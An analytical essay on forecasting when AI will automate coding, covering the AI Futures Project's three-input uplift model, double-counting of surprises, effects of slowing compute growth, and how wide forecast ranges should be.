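In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model of when AI will fully automate coding. It has only three inputs, so the effect of each is easy to see. The milestone it forecasts is an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model measures progress by coding uplift. It tracks the gain, which is uplift minus 1, and assumes that this gain doubles at a steady pace. The wait is then

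months = doubling time × log₂((finish line − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a finish line of 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that points to May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Wait from August 2026 |
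|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 months |
| Current uplift of 1.5 | 26 months |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 months |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Gain doubles every 7 months | 30 months |
| Finish line of 32 | 25 months |

The highest current uplift in the table is 4, from Anthropic's April staff survey. The lowest is 1.04, from the bottom of the range in METR's newer study of developers. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

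Kokotajlo's doubling time also relies on Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 between two surveys seven months apart. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

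The two surveys aren't fully comparable, because the first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Exaggeration by staff would distort the doubling time only if the degree of exaggeration changed between the surveys.

For most disagreements about these inputs, the rate matters more than the starting level. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to seven adds 8.5 months. Changing the level would add as much only if current uplift were about 1.3, a gain less than a third as large as Kokotajlo estimates. But if METR's measurements are close to the truth, the level is the larger uncertainty, because each halving of the current gain adds five months and going from an uplift of 2 to 1.04 takes more than four halvings.

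The finish line affects the forecast least. Setting it at 32, as the project's more detailed model does in the median case, adds less than four months.

This forecast already needs updating. If the gain has doubled every five months since August, uplift has risen from 2 to about 2.7. Entering 2 again in December would give a date in September 2028, four months too late under the model's own assumptions.

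The project's forecasters have also changed their views. By November 2026, all of them thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher, which should be at least as hard to achieve as automated coding, would probably arrive during 2027. The simple model would give a date before the end of 2027 only if the gain doubled every 3.8 months or if uplift in August had been about 3.1.

### Counting the same surprise twice

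When AI does better than expected, a forecaster can easily overcorrect by counting the whole surprise twice, once as an error in the starting level and again as an error in the rate of progress.

Suppose a forecaster thought that the best time horizon was 1 hour and doubled every six months. Six months later they expect 2 hours, but the measured horizon is 4. An error in either the starting level or the rate could explain this. If the true starting level was 2 hours and the rate was right, the horizon will be 16 hours a year after that measurement. If the starting level was right but horizons double every three months, it will be 64 hours.

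Making both corrections gives a starting level of 2 hours and a doubling time of three months. That would put today's horizon at 8 hours, twice the highest measured value, and next year's at 128 hours. A forecaster can catch this mistake by running the corrected forecast from its original date and checking that it reproduces today's measured horizon.

Double counting evidence is harder to notice when the second correction is to the capability level being forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That model's measured horizon was also part of the evidence for the faster doubling time.

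If the 80% time horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles at regular intervals, the faster rate alone brings the date forward by about 18 months, and the lower threshold brings it forward by another six. The project's full model, by contrast, lets growth speed up and also used new data. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both changes are reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its time horizon implied. If it was impressive only because its horizon was long, lowering the threshold counts the same evidence twice. The changes don't seem to have overcorrected the forecast, since the project moved its dates earlier again later in the year.

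### Correcting a forecast that someone has already corrected

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so the average error of old forecasts can be a bad guide to correcting new ones. People who predicted FrontierMath scores after o3's announcement gave a median forecast of about 51%, which was already ten points too high. Replacing the 2% baseline in their forecasts with 24% would have raised the median to 94%.

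Experts can make this mistake too. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer expected the FrontierMath record to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and later still thought that a forecast of 75% would have been reasonable at the time. The record reached 40.7%. The reviewer blamed the error on reading too much into o3's result and assuming that AI would solve problems in the order of their official difficulty.

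Applying the pace multiplier can cause the same problem. The AI Futures Project calculates that if AI is progressing at 75% of the pace in AI 2027, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But slowing the project's newer forecasts by the same factor would make no sense, because its forecasters had already seen how 2025 and early 2026 turned out. Kokotajlo set his median only one month earlier than the model's.

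### What if computing power grows more slowly?

A forecast that extends a well-measured rate of progress can still be wrong if the inputs behind that progress are growing more slowly than before. Computing power is the easiest input to track.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

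AI chip sales and the total computing power of AI chips can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI's latest one-year figure for the total is 2.6 times, which suggests that most of this slowdown has already happened.

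The slowdown may not immediately affect the companies with the best models, because they can take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's probably grew even faster. Epoch AI also estimates that spending on computing has recently grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*.

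A forecaster who looked only at raw computing power would also underestimate how many AI agents companies can run, because newer chips do more useful work for agents per unit of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing power grew 2.6 times.

Even if the slowdown reached the leading companies, it would justify only a modest correction. In the figures Crox used, effective compute grew nearly 11-fold a year, with training computation contributing a factor of 3.6. If growth in training computation slowed to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year.

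On a logarithmic scale, that is about 15% slower. If time horizons keep pace with effective compute on that scale, a doubling time of four months would become 4.7 months, and the time horizon forecast for a year ahead would fall by about a quarter. The correction should be larger if better algorithms depend on more computing power for experiments, because a shortage of computing power would then slow algorithmic progress too.

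Forecasters sometimes allow for a slowdown before it appears in the data. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project assumed in its August forecast that it would grow only five to seven times a year, because it expected the pace to fall soon. Outdated inputs can also make a forecast too conservative. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, noted that its model still used projections of computing power from December 2025, and that he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had then.

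### How wide should the range be?

A corrected forecast can still be wrong, so it needs a range as well as a central estimate. If the AI Digest respondents who gave 80% ranges had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of those ranges would have contained the outcome.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
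| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| AI company revenue | 57.7% |

For the five benchmarks, the average is 81%, which is almost exactly right, but the ranges for revenue were much too narrow. Since everyone was forecasting the same few outcomes, these percentages depend heavily on how surprising 2025 happened to be. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, also found that people forecasting AI progress gave ranges that were too narrow.

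One way to choose a range is to estimate the uncertainty in the level and the rate separately. If the two are independent, then for a forecast t months ahead

total uncertainty = √(level uncertainty² + (t × rate uncertainty)²)

Suppose a forecaster's standard error is half a doubling for the current time horizon and 0.05 doublings a month for the rate. Six months ahead, the 80% range extends a factor of about 1.7 above and below the central forecast. Two years ahead, the factor is 3.2. These ranges are still too narrow, because the formula leaves out random jumps and the chance that the trend itself will change.

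Testing one input at a time also makes a forecast look more certain than it is. In the uplift model, a current uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months give a wait of nine months, while an uplift of 1.5 and a doubling time of seven months give a wait of 37 months. Both combinations are plausible, though errors in both inputs that shift the forecast in the same direction are less likely than an error in one.

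The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagreed about how much to trust their model. The model's three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged they might have been biased toward confirming their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple model's results before choosing his uplift figures.

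Halstead widened the range instead. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors nobody had thought of. Lifland made a similar adjustment because an earlier one had worked well. The 2025 model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030, which he now thinks was closer to the truth.
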